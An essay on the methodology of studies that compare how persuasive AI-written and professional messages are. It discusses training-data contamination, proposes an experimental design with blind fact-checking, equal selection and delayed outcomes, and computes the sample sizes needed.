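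GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it couldn't have included the CDC's 2021 posts about COVID-19 vaccines. But a model can also learn from professional text in its prompt. In the propaganda experiment, the prompt included three real propaganda articles on unrelated topics, so GPT-3 could copy their style without having trained on the originals. Any originals that were online by 2019 could also have been in its training text.

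GPT-4o's training data probably included the health authorities' web pages on HPV, or other pages with the same facts. If so, the chatbots may have done about as well with parents as the agency text partly because they repeated what the agencies had written.

If the model has already seen the professional's message, the result could change in two ways. If the model repeats the professional's arguments, the two messages will tend to have similar effects, and the comparison may be little evidence of who writes better. If it improves on those arguments, its message may be more persuasive, but only with the professional's help. A campaign that just wants the most persuasive text may not care, unless it plans to dismiss its writers, because on a new issue there might be no professional text for the model to learn from.

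GPT-4 can't have trained on the political consultants' messages, since the consultants wrote them for the experiment. Later models could have, because Hackenburg and colleagues published the messages online, along with the evidence of how well they worked. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore commission new messages.

When researchers have to use archival messages, they can choose some from before the model's training cutoff and some from after it. If the model outperforms both sets by the same margin, prior exposure probably doesn't explain its lead. Researchers should also search the model's output for long passages that match the professional texts, although this won't find ideas that the model borrowed and reworded.

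### A design that would answer most objections

A better experiment could work as follows:

1. The researchers give professionals, crowdworkers and a model the same brief, which states the issue, audience, purpose and word limit, and requires a source for every factual claim.
2. About 100 professionals from many firms and 100 crowdworkers each write three drafts. Both groups include people from across the political spectrum, and they have the same deadline and the same reward for success. The model writes 100 sets of three drafts.
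3. A fact-checker who doesn't know the authors checks every draft. The researchers report how many fail from each source.
4. For each set of three, the researchers choose one draft at random. A test audience chooses another. New participants then read messages from both collections, so the researchers can measure persuasiveness with and without selection.
5. In a separate comparison, some professionals work in teams, in their usual format and with time to test their work. The model's operators get the same budget.
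6. The researchers measure opinion immediately and at least a month later, as well as an action such as donating or signing a petition.

If the researchers also use archival messages, they should draw them at random from all that meet criteria they set in advance.

Existing studies have already met several parts of this design:

| Part of the design | How far studies have met it |
|---|---|
| Shared brief | The consultant experiment nearly met it, but asked consultants for a "message" and GPT-4 for an "argument". |
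| Many authors | The live-chat experiments had 132 crowdworkers, but no more than 19 canvassers in any one study. |
| Random sampling on both sides | Wack and colleagues drew ten propaganda articles at random from before the switch to AI and ten from after it. |
| Equal selection | Some studies selected nothing on either side, but none seems to have selected from several drafts in the same way on both sides. |
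| Crowdworkers and professionals together | The live-chat experiments had both, but in separate studies about five months apart. |
| Delayed outcomes | The HPV trial followed parents for 45 days, and the live-chat researchers followed participants for about five to ten months. |
| Behaviour | Researchers have measured donations to charity, wine purchases and reported vaccinations. |

Some research with crowdworkers has examined selection. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, some participants read messages that people had selected from a model's output, while others read messages by lay writers. Including a similar group in a study with professionals would show how much selection adds, but people would also need to select from the professionals' drafts.

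The delayed outcome would probably determine how large the experiment has to be. In the follow-up to the three live-chat studies of political opinion, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The models' lead was still detectable, but it shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). These figures combine canvassers with debaters and lay people, so they don't show whether the models kept a lead over the professionals.

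Measuring a 1.5-point lead with the same relative precision as a 5.6-point lead takes about 14 times as many people, since (5.6 ÷ 1.5)² is roughly 14. Only about two thirds of the participants came back for the follow-up, so researchers would have to recruit even more people at the start.
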